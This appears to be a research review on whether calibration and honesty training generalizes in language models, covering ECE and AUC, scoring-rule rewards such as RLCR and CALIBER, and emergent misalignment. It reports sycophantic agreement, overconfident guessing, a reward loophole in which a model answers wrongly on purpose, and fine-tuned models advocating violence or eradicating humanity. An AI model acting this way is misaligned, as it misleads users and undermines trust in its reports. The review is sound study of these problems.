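# Whether post-training gives language models general epistemic habits

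## Epistemic habits, calibration and post-training

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. Developers then train it further, in a stage called post-training, to answer questions, follow instructions and carry out tasks. Part of post-training concerns epistemic habits, which are regular ways of handling evidence and uncertainty, such as checking a claim, hedging when unsure, or revising an answer that someone has shown to be wrong. Developers can train on only a small share of the situations a model will encounter, so it matters a good deal whether these habits carry over to the rest.

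Suppose developers reward a model for admitting doubt about medical questions. Should we expect it to admit doubt when a user later asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable? Another user might run the model as an agent, which calls tools such as a search engine over many steps. If one search returns nothing, should we expect the model to report that instead of inventing a result?

Published results are mixed. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5% of a model's training data with health conversations in which the model was rewarded for beneficial behavior. It beat a baseline trained with the same amount of computing on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language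 Models*, trained models to give accurate confidence in single answers, then asked them which of two questions they were more likely to get right. The training brought no reliable gain on that second task. Neither result settles the case of the lease. The non-health evaluations that the OpenAI team highlights measure behaviors such as deception and reward hacking (gaming the scoring of a task), which are quite different from doubt about the law.

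### What post-training does

Before post-training, a model only continues text. In an example from Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida and a calendar entry for 2009, as a web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers in two sentences and stops.

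Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses piece by piece, much as it learned to predict text in pretraining. If the responses include "I don't know" or "I am about 60% sure", the model learns to produce such phrases when the preceding text looks like the examples. A model that learned them from questions about medical symptoms might therefore fail to use them when asked about a lease.

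In preference training, people (or a model standing in for them) compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The classic version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate reward model to predict these judgments and then adjust the language model towards responses that score well. Direct preference optimization takes less compute because it trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. Both methods act on whole responses and also show the model what to avoid. Lambert says that preference training generalizes far better across domains than supervised fine-tuning.

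Good generalization is harmful if the preference pairs reinforce the wrong habit. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) measures how often the open model OLMo-3-7B sycophantically agrees with users at each stage of its post-training. The rate more than doubles after the preference stage and remains elevated through the reinforcement learning that follows. Pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophantic agreement than pairs from a preference heuristic.

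Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks whose results a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the successful ones more probable. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so guessing can only help. Developers who want accurate confidence have to reward it separately, with a scoring rule. Even then, *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning can only reinforce attempts the model already makes, and models rarely express low confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three models were sampled on mathematics questions, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5.

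The order and size of the post-training stages vary. Lambert reports that Tülu 3 used roughly a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, a million preference pairs and ten thousand prompts for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, alternated between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* reports that developers building agents often skip preference training and apply reinforcement learning directly to a model that already follows instructions. So a chat assistant and an agent built from the same base model may have acquired their epistemic habits through quite different training.

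An older dispute is whether post-training changes more than a model's style. *LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposed that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities before post-training, which then teaches it which formats to use with people. If that were right, training a model to admit doubt would teach it little more than a manner of speaking. Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong. Base models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems begin to write out long chains of reasoning, and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. This is good evidence that post-training can change more than tone, but weaker evidence about humility, because a model could reason better everywhere and still hedge only where its training data contained hedging.

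### Ability and habit

A model may fail to admit doubt because it lacks the ability, having no usable information about its likely errors. It may also have that information but lack the habit of using or reporting it.

There is decent evidence that models have some of this ability. Steyvers and colleagues review earlier work in which accuracy correlates with both the probabilities a model assigns to its own words and the agreement among its answers to a repeated question. The confidence that models state when asked tends to track accuracy less closely than these signals do. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports an experiment on Google's Gemma 3 27B. The experimenters found a direction in the model's internal numbers that separates high from low confidence, and shifted the numbers along it while the model ran. The model declined to answer 66.5%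 of the time under the strongest shift towards low confidence, and 7.0% of the time under the strongest shift towards high confidence. So the model has an internal state something like confidence, and its choice to answer in this task depends on that state.

However, the ability has gaps. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how likely they were to get it right. The correlation between prediction and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73 on held-out topics. This slightly overstates the effect of training, because the "before" figure comes from asking the model in words and the "after" figure from a trained readout of its internal state. The predictions tracked accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant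 ones they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly the model favored one option over the others. Consistency is a reasonable proxy for accuracy except when a model reliably picks the same wrong option, and in those cases the trained predictions were far too high.

How well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones also depends on when the model states it. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence on mathematics problems separated them well when stated after solving the problem, but no better than chance when stated before.

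This complicates the lease case. If the medical model gives a wrong answer in a confident tone, more training in how to express doubt will help only if the model has some signal of when its legal answers are wrong. A model could also err in the opposite direction and attach "I may be mistaken" to every legal answer, including those that warrant confidence, and a careless evaluator would score this as humility.

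Psychologists have long made a similar distinction in people. Jonathan Baron identified actively open-minded thinking as an important thinking disposition, and *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) contrasts such dispositions with cognitive capacities like working memory. Its examples of dispositions include a tendency to match the strength of one's opinion to the evidence, which is close to what developers want from a model.

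Here, a disposition means a lasting property of a language model that produces a kind of behavior across many suitable situations, including new ones. For a disposition to hedge when unsure, the suitable situations are those in which the model is unsure, so a model that hedges about everything, including easy questions, doesn't have that disposition. Surface behavior resembles a disposition but depends on cues such as format, wording or a familiar type of question. These are working definitions, and philosophers have analyzed dispositions in much finer detail.

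### Calibration and discrimination

Most experiments in this area measure stated confidence, the probability or verbal degree of certainty that a model gives for its own answer. Calibration is the agreement between that confidence and the share of answers that are correct. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

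$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ the number of answers overall. Lower is better.

Discrimination, which is separate from calibration, is the extent to which right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. AUC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) counts a tie as half, so uninformative confidence scores 0.5.

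Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gives 90% confidence every time and gets 60 right. All its answers fall in one bin, where confidence is 0.90 and accuracy 0.60, so its ECE is 0.30. Its right answers have the same confidence as its wrong ones, so its AUC is 0.5.

Suppose its developers now train the model to report 60% confidence in every answer. Its ECE drops to 0, a perfect score, but its AUC is still 0.5, and a user cannot tell which 40 answers to distrust. Good calibration alone therefore does not show that a model can distinguish its wrong answers from its right ones. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns of this degenerate case.

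Another model also gets 60 of 100 questions right, but it gives 80% confidence on fifty questions, where it gets 40 right, and 40% on the other fifty, where it gets 20 right. Its ECE is also 0, but its AUC is about 0.71. A model can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. If it gives 99% confidence to each of its 60 right answers and 95% to each of its 40 wrong ones, it has a perfect AUC of 1 but an ECE of about 0.37, using bins a tenth wide.

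In practice, some trained models come close to giving the constant answer. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalizes miscalibrated confidence. ECE fell but AUC did not rise, because the model had only shifted its responses among a few favored values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a milder version, in which training on calibration alone, with few labeled examples, seems to teach a model its average accuracy but little about individual answers.

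If a model gives the same confidence for every answer, its calibration carries over to a new domain only if its accuracy is the same there. A model that always gives 60% is perfectly calibrated on medical questions if it gets 60% of them right. If it gets 40% of legal questions right, its expected calibration error (ECE) on those questions is 0.20, even though it still gives 60% every time.

### Three kinds of generalization

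A trained habit might carry over to new subjects, to new tasks or formats, or to situations where someone pressures the model to abandon it. Evidence that a habit carries over in one of these ways is poor evidence that it carries over in the others.

Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini on academic questions, school mathematics and trivia, then tested it on legal questions. AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.63, and ECE fell from 0.33 to 0.20. On school mathematics, which was part of the training, AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.06. The gains in law and mathematics are hard to compare, because the mathematics test over-represented questions on which the model had given varying answers, and the model started with a much higher ECE there. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, AUC improved from 0.67 to 0.73 but ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18. The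 effect of the training therefore seems to carry over to new subjects, but modestly and unevenly.

A model may need the same self-knowledge in a new task or format, such as choosing which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly, declining to answer, or reporting a failed search. Steyvers and colleagues found that training on numerical confidence did not reliably improve comparisons between questions, and training on comparisons did not improve numerical confidence. Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks improved both, including on new subjects, but neither task was then new to the model. OpenAI's results are more encouraging for agents that use tools. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that a model rewarded for beneficial traits across many domains did better on an evaluation of deceptive tool use, though they had not explicitly trained it to behave well when using tools. This result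 comes from one of 53 evaluations and from the laboratory that developed the method.

Pressure can come from a user who insists, from a prompt that instructs the model to behave otherwise, or from further training. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the last two. Their model resisted harmful prompts better than the baseline, and its behavior degraded less after they trained it to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. They say they have not yet isolated the sources of these effects. Resistance is also not always desirable. A model should not abandon a correct answer because a user is annoyed, but it should abandon a wrong one once the user has produced the evidence.

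## Training models to state calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers favors guessing. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the model also states a confidence, that number doesn't affect the reward, so a guess at "99% sure" earns as much as the same guess at "30% sure".

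This reward favors neither honest nor exaggerated statements of confidence, but models trained with it end up stating near certainty. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. With a reward for correct answers alone, accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the model finished with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50. A model that gave 100% confidence for every answer would get the same scores, because it would be wrong 37% of the time and its confidence would never vary. The ECE also matches constant 100% confidence on the six datasets not used in training, where accuracy was 53.9% and ECE was 0.46.

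In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), who work at Cohere, report the same pattern for a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. After training on mathematics with a correctness reward, the model answered 38.6% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA correctly, with an ECE of 0.61.

A drop in ECE on the training task can hide this. On HotpotQA, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because the model answered more questions correctly while remaining just as confident. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly moved and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

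### Calibration before and after post-training

Training models to state their confidence predates reasoning models. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers, using its measured accuracy on each subtask as the target. Steyvers and colleagues point out that every question in a subtask therefore had the same target. A model could do well by learning which kinds of question it often gets wrong, without learning which individual answers are wrong.

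OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. OpenAI measured the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the options in multiple-choice questions, which can differ from the confidence a model states, so the result does not show that post-training worsens calibration in general. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that in models trained with human feedback, stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' own probabilities.

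For reasoning models those probabilities are harder to use. Damani and colleagues averaged the probabilities of the words in the final answer and got an ECE of 0.36 on HotpotQA, about as bad as that of the stated confidence. They explain that the model has usually already reached an answer in its reasoning, so it gives the words of that answer a probability near 1 when it writes them out. The same probabilities had an AUC of 0.72, the highest of any method they tried on that dataset. So the probabilities, unlike the stated confidence, still contained information about which answers were wrong.

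Since GPT-4, researchers have also used rewards that score the model's stated confidence. Rewarding correctness alone still damages calibration in new subjects, as the results above show, but scoring confidence can reverse the damage. The loss of calibration therefore seems to come from what developers reward and to be avoidable in post-training.

### Why a squared penalty favors honesty

Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is correct and $c$ the confidence that the model states. The Brier score, which meteorologists introduced for judging forecasts, charges a penalty of $(1-c)^2$ if the answer is right and $c^2$ if it is wrong. On average the model pays

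$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

Expanding the first form and regrouping gives the second. Its last term, $p(1-p)$, doesn't depend on the stated confidence. The term $(c-p)^2$ is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at $c = p$. If the model has a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.9 gives an average penalty of 0.57, while 0.3 gives 0.21, which is the lowest possible.

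Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between confidence and outcome, $1-c$ for a right answer and $c$ for a wrong one. With a 30% chance of being right, a model would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 0.3 but only 0.30 for stating 0. A model trained on that penalty would learn to state a confidence of 0 or 1. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if stating one's true confidence minimizes the expected penalty, as it does for the Brier score.

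The Brier score also rewards discrimination, unlike ECE. The two models in the previous section each got 60 of 100 questions right with a perfect ECE of 0. The one that gives 60% confidence every time has a Brier score of 0.24, while the one that gives 80% on an easier half and 40% on a harder half has a better score of 0.20. So a model trained on this penalty gains by telling its good answers from its bad ones, if it can. If it can't, its best policy is to state its average accuracy every time.

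The derivation shows which behavior gets the highest score on the questions that developers grade, but it doesn't guarantee honesty outside the training data. A model might produce that behavior using a general sense of its own reliability or cues particular to those questions, and it would receive the same penalty either way.

### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

A model trained only with a Brier penalty could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately absurd answer and stating a confidence of 0. Even with calibrated confidence, the expected penalty is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the answer is right, and this is zero whether the answer is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Xu and colleagues (2024) and Stangel and colleagues (2025) had already used scoring rules as rewards for calibration alone, and Damani and colleagues warn that larger models may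 find this loophole.

Their own method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), adds the Brier penalty to the usual reward for correctness:

$$R = \text{correct} - (c - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model states its confidence honestly, the expected reward is $p - p(1-p)$, which simplifies to $p^2$. An honest guess with a 30% chance of success earns 0.09 and a deliberately wrong answer earns 0, so the model should always give the answer it thinks most likely to be right. RLCR still encourages guessing. What it adds is a reason to report that the answer is a guess.

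Some proper scoring rules can't replace the Brier penalty here. The logarithmic rule gives a penalty of $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Honest confidence minimizes the expected penalty under this rule too, but the penalties have no upper limit. With the same correctness reward added, an honest 30% guess has an expected reward of about −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence still gets 0. The model would therefore do better by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that however large the reward for correctness is, the problem remains for answers that are unlikely enough to be right.

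The main RLCR experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions were missing one of the two relevant paragraphs and another third were missing both, so that the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. On held-out HotpotQA questions, RLCR reduced ECE to 0.03 and kept accuracy at 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from training with the correctness reward alone.

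The out-of-distribution tests covered trivia, obscure facts, common sense, science and two sets of mathematics problems. Average ECE was 0.40 before any of this training, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after RLCR. AUC was 0.54, 0.50 and 0.68 respectively. Accuracy was 56.2% after RLCR, slightly higher than for the other two models.

Discrimination held up much better than calibration when the subject changed. AUC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 elsewhere, while ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The model may have learned to detect signs of an unreliable answer, which might be similar across many subjects and would help it rank its answers. But to state accurate confidence levels, it would also need information about its accuracy in the new subject, which it was not given. This is only suggestive because the averages cover datasets of very different difficulty. When the group trained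 a model on mathematics instead, both measures got worse on other subjects, with AUC falling from 0.67 to 0.60 and ECE rising from 0.10 to 0.25.

Damani and colleagues suggest three reasons the training carries over to new subjects: writing about uncertainty helps, confidence learned alongside changing accuracy may be more robust, and a model judging its own answers can use the internal information that produced them. They tested the first by telling the trained model to skip the written analysis, which raised its ECE on the new subjects from 0.21 to 0.26. When they had the model rewarded only for correctness write an analysis, its ECE fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. So most of the benefit came from the reward, and the model kept most of it without writing about its uncertainty.

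Some evidence also supports the idea about internal information. The group trained a second copy of the model just to judge the answers of the correctness-only model. This judge was nearly as good as RLCR on HotpotQA, with an AUC of 0.66, but on the other subjects its AUC was only 0.58, against 0.68 for RLCR. The comparison is imperfect because the judge learned by supervised training and RLCR by reinforcement learning.

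Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error is often still high outside the training domain. On unfamiliar questions, the model can also give contradictory answers on different attempts and state high confidence in each, so its confidence in mutually exclusive answers adds up to more than 1. Fine-tuning on 500 written analyses before the reinforcement learning on mathematics lowered out-of-distribution ECE to 0.18, but that variant answered only 43.8% of out-of-distribution questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

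### Confidence targets from repeated sampling

Supervised fine-tuning needs a target confidence for every example, but no one knows a model's true chance of answering a particular question correctly. To estimate it, Steyvers and colleagues asked the model each question ten times, with settings that let its answers vary, and counted how many answers matched the most common one. They used the model's accuracy on questions with that level of agreement as the target. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, agreement among eight of ten answers might give a target of only 0.35, because the model often gave the same wrong answer repeatedly.

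The training examples paired this target with the model's own most common answer, whether or not it was correct. The model therefore learned no new facts, and its accuracy stayed about the same. This makes changes in AUC easier to interpret, since AUC can also change when a model gets better at the questions.

Steyvers and colleagues also trained with the raw agreement among samples as the target, skipping the lookup. AUC was about the same, but ECE on MMLU-Pro was 0.31 instead of 0.05. So the model could learn which answers to doubt from agreement alone, but it needed the lookup to learn how much to doubt them. The lookup reflects accuracy in the training subjects, though, and eight matching answers out of ten might correspond to a quite different accuracy in law. This is one reason to expect calibration to carry over to new subjects less well than discrimination.

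The gains were large within a subject. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on new problems of the same kind fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its AUC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The drop in ECE would be somewhat smaller in ordinary use. The researchers had removed some of the questions on which all ten samples agreed, so accuracy was 23% in the test set, compared with 46% in the full dataset. If the model was equally confident across the full dataset, its starting ECE there would have been closer to 0.5.

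After training on academic questions, mathematics and trivia together, AUC on new subjects rose by 0.05 on average and ECE fell by only 0.03. ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.18 on medical questions and by more on legal ones, but it rose on TruthfulQA, which reduced the average improvement. A plausible explanation is that the low accuracy in the training data taught the model to lower its confidence generally, which helps where it was badly overconfident but can hurt where it was already fairly well calibrated.

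For a user with a question about a lease, it matters more that the model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones than that it is calibrated. The trained model's AUC of 0.63 on legal questions is too low to rely on.

Training the model to choose which of two questions it would get right improved its choices in new subjects about as much as training it to rate its confidence improved its ratings. But neither kind of training reliably helped with the other task. After training on comparisons alone, the AUC of the model's numerical ratings fell by 0.02 and their ECE did not change. After training on ratings alone, the model's accuracy on comparisons changed by 0.00 overall.

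Compared with training on ratings alone, joint training on several confidence tasks raised the AUC of GPT-4.1-mini's ratings from 0.75 to 0.79 on medical questions and from 0.63 to 0.66 on legal ones, and lowered ECE to 0.15 on both. It also improved the model's comparisons in new subjects. Llama 3.1 70B's ratings improved with joint training too, but its comparisons got worse. Its score for picking the question on which its sampled answers agreed more was 0.69 after comparison training alone and 0.66 after joint training. Joint training can therefore help, but the study covered only two models and their comparison results moved in opposite directions, so we shouldn't expect it to help everywhere.

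### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state its confidence before it starts a problem or after it finishes. Finlay and colleagues argue that these estimates measure different things. Before starting, the model can only estimate how often it would solve a problem like this, whereas afterwards it can look at a particular solution and estimate whether it is right.

Their method, CALIBER, trains both estimates with Brier penalties but gives them different targets. Suppose the model attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice. The target for the early estimate is 0.25 on all eight attempts, while the target for the late estimate is 1 on the two successes and 0 on the six failures. The early estimate collapsed to a few values when all the rewards started together, so they first trained it without the late one, for 400 of the 500 training steps in the 7B model and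 100 of the 500 in the 30B model. For the remaining steps, they added the late estimate and a reward for correct answers.

All the training problems were math problems with numerical answers. The tests outside math were GPQA, TriviaQA (trivia questions) and SimpleQA (questions about obscure facts). The table gives the late estimate's ECE, then its AUC. "RLCR" is the group's own reimplementation under shared training conditions.

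| Model and test | Before | Correctness reward only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.21 / 0.64 | 0.21 / 0.50 | 0.09 / 0.75 | 0.03 / 0.81 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.42 / 0.58 | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.15 / 0.60 | 0.09 / 0.59 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.28 / 0.76 | 0.32 / 0.67 | 0.16 / 0.81 | 0.08 / 0.81 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.72 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.63 | 0.55 / 0.66 | 0.30 / 0.67 |
| 30B, mathematics | 0.14 / 0.61 | 0.16 / 0.53 | 0.03 / 0.81 | 0.02 / 0.80 |
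| 30B, GPQA | 0.25 / 0.63 | 0.40 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.62 | 0.03 / 0.73 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.14 / 0.81 | 0.11 / 0.86 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.89 / 0.58 | 0.94 / 0.51 | 0.44 / 0.67 | 0.40 / 0.67 |

The best evidence of transfer here is the 30B model's result on TriviaQA. The model was trained on mathematics, but its confidence became much better at separating right answers from wrong ones about history and entertainment, with AUC rising from 0.60 to 0.86. This is hard to explain as just a change in how the model talks, since sounding less sure of everything would not improve AUC.

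On GPQA, by contrast, CALIBER cut the 7B model's ECE from 0.42 to 0.09 but did not change its AUC. The model's confidence came closer to its accuracy overall, but a user would be no better able to tell which science answers to distrust. Judged by ECE alone, this result would look as successful as the one on TriviaQA.

The adjustment greatly reduced the models' confidence on SimpleQA from near certainty, but they remained overconfident. Both got about 5% of the questions right, so an ECE of 0.30 or 0.40 means that their average confidence was still roughly 35% or 45%.

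Two training methods can produce similarly calibrated confidence on the training subject but differ in calibration on other subjects. In an ablation of CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that the early estimate was trained on single attempts and the late one on the success rate over all attempts. On mathematics, the training subject, the swapped 7B model was slightly better calibrated than CALIBER, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028. On SimpleQA its ECE was 0.53 against CALIBER's 0.30, and it was also worse calibrated on GPQA and TriviaQA.

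The comparison between methods needs some caution because Cohere's researchers tested their own method on their own models and used simplified versions of the rival methods, except RLCR. They also chose which checkpoint to report by its scores on the mathematics test, though they made no further selection for the other subjects.

The RLCR and CALIBER experiments tested the trained models on new subjects but kept the output format from training, which had a labelled place for a confidence number. The experiments therefore don't show whether the models would express doubt unprompted in ordinary conversation.

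### Sampling from a requested distribution

"Calibration" can also mean producing outputs at the frequencies a prompt calls for. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned twelve models to produce random numbers from distributions named in the prompt. If a user repeatedly asks for a random whole number from 1 to 10, a model calibrated in this sense should produce each number about 10% of the time. No single number is correct, so the model cannot be overconfident in its answer.

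Error fell by a median factor of two to four on families of distributions outside the training, and the models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. Some models got worse at arithmetic reasoning. Baldelli and colleagues distinguish their subject from uncertainty about knowledge, so their result is not evidence that honest confidence generalizes. Varying answers can even conflict with honest confidence on factual questions, because a model that knows the capital of Australia should give the same answer every time.

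### Separate routines or untrained outputs

The failure to transfer between rating and comparing is the result that counts most against the idea that confidence training produces a general habit. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned "distinct metacognitive routines" for the two tasks. On this reading, a model trained to rate its answers has learned to rate, and we have no reason to expect that skill to help when it has to decline a question or report a failed search.

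Another possible explanation is that the model has one signal of its own reliability but has learned to express it in only one format. Before training, GPT-4.1-mini put most of its ratings at around 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. Training on comparisons might teach it to use the signal when choosing between "Q1" and "Q2" without changing its tendency to give those few ratings. Its ratings would then be no more informative than before, which is what the study found. Experiments on internal confidence signals, covered in a later section, make it plausible that such a signal exists.

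The results on TruthfulQA fit this fairly well. After training on ratings, the model rated a right answer above a wrong one 73% of the time. When asked directly which of two questions it would get right, the same model chose correctly only 44% of the time. The two figures come from different pairs of questions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the model had useful information that it didn't use. On medical questions, the figures were nearly equal, at 75% and 74%.

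*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) uses a similar signal to train another output, the precision of the model's answer. For example, a model whose sampled answers disagree about the day Einstein was born but agree on 1879 is taught to answer with the year. For questions about dates and places, Ellinger and Groh sampled 20 answers each and trained the model to give the most precise answer that at least 16 samples supported, or "I don't know" if the samples shared nothing. They also included some questions of other kinds, for which they tested whether the model could pick the correct answer from a list.

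After training, all four models gave vaguer answers more often when the original model had been less confident, including on three datasets not used in training. The strength of the effect varied widely. The odds of a vaguer answer were about 11 times higher at low confidence than at high confidence for Qwen3.5-9B on one dataset, but only 1.3 times higher for the smallest model on SimpleQA.

This supports the idea that the same kind of signal can drive quite different outputs, but it doesn't show that training one output also improves the others. A model can even lose some of one way of handling uncertainty as it learns another. In Gemma 4 31B, the original model's answers won more comparisons than the fine-tuned model's, mostly because fine-tuning had replaced an admission of ignorance with a wrong answer.

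Joint training may have improved GPT-4.1-mini because the two tasks came to share a signal, or because the model learned to express an existing signal in both formats. Steyvers and colleagues leave this open. Llama's decline on comparisons is some evidence against a single signal, since more practice in expressing it should help. But two kinds of training can interfere with each other even when they draw on the same information.

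The design of the transfer test also makes the failure harder to interpret. In the main results, the models faced a new task and new subjects at once. Training improved AUC by only about 0.05 in new subjects even when the task stayed the same, so there was little improvement to transfer. The tasks differ in timing as well, since a model rates its confidence after answering but compares two questions before answering either. If Finlay and colleagues are right that early and late confidence are different estimates, a model could judge itself consistently and still fail to transfer what it learned.

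On balance, a single confidence signal that the model hasn't been trained to use in every task explains the results at least as well as separate routines do. A fairer test would keep the subjects and the timing fixed, then measure how many examples a model trained on confidence ratings needs to learn comparisons. If it needs far fewer than a model without that training, the two tasks probably share something. Under either explanation, a model that gives good confidence ratings has not necessarily learned to act on its doubts, so developers still have to train or test each behavior that matters.

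## How narrow fine-tuning changes behavior in unrelated areas

The effects of confidence training carried over only modestly to new subjects and hardly at all to new tasks. Other kinds of fine-tuning have much broader effects. After training on a narrow set of bad examples, a model may give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. If a few thousand bad examples can do this, a similar number of good ones might make a model more honest or humble in general. That depends on why the bad behavior spreads, which researchers still disagree about.

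### The insecure-code experiment

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took GPT-4o, which OpenAI had already trained to be a helpful assistant, and fine-tuned it on about 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security vulnerability. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the responses did not mention the flaw.

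The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers advocated eradicating humanity, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, or told users to electrocute themselves. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude garbled text, above 50 for coherence. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance.

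The most informative part of the experiment is a control in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same vulnerable code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that learning to write insecure code was not enough to cause it. The two versions differed in implied intent, because vulnerable code helps someone who teaches security but harms someone who only wanted a working program. What a model generalizes from a response therefore depends partly on the request.

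This control worked less clearly in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned on both versions in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The model gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time after the insecure-code training and 4.5–8.0% after the security-course training, the reverse of the expected order. Nadaf did find a difference in the expected direction in the first training update, but it was only about 7% of the effect that the two datasets had in common. The evidence that implied intent matters is therefore good for GPT-4o but weak for this model, which became only slightly misaligned in either case.

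Fine-tuning on data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including law, health, mathematics and car maintenance, with a correct, a subtly wrong and an obviously wrong answer to each. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong answers in any one field made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. For example, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

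Reinforcement learning can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for inaccurate answers in a single field, it became misaligned in others. A reward is only a number, so it gives the model much less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

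Fine-tuning can cause some misalignment even when the data is good. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too. Further fine-tuning on any data can weaken earlier safety training, so an experiment without a control trained on good answers will overstate the effect of bad ones.

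### The persona explanation

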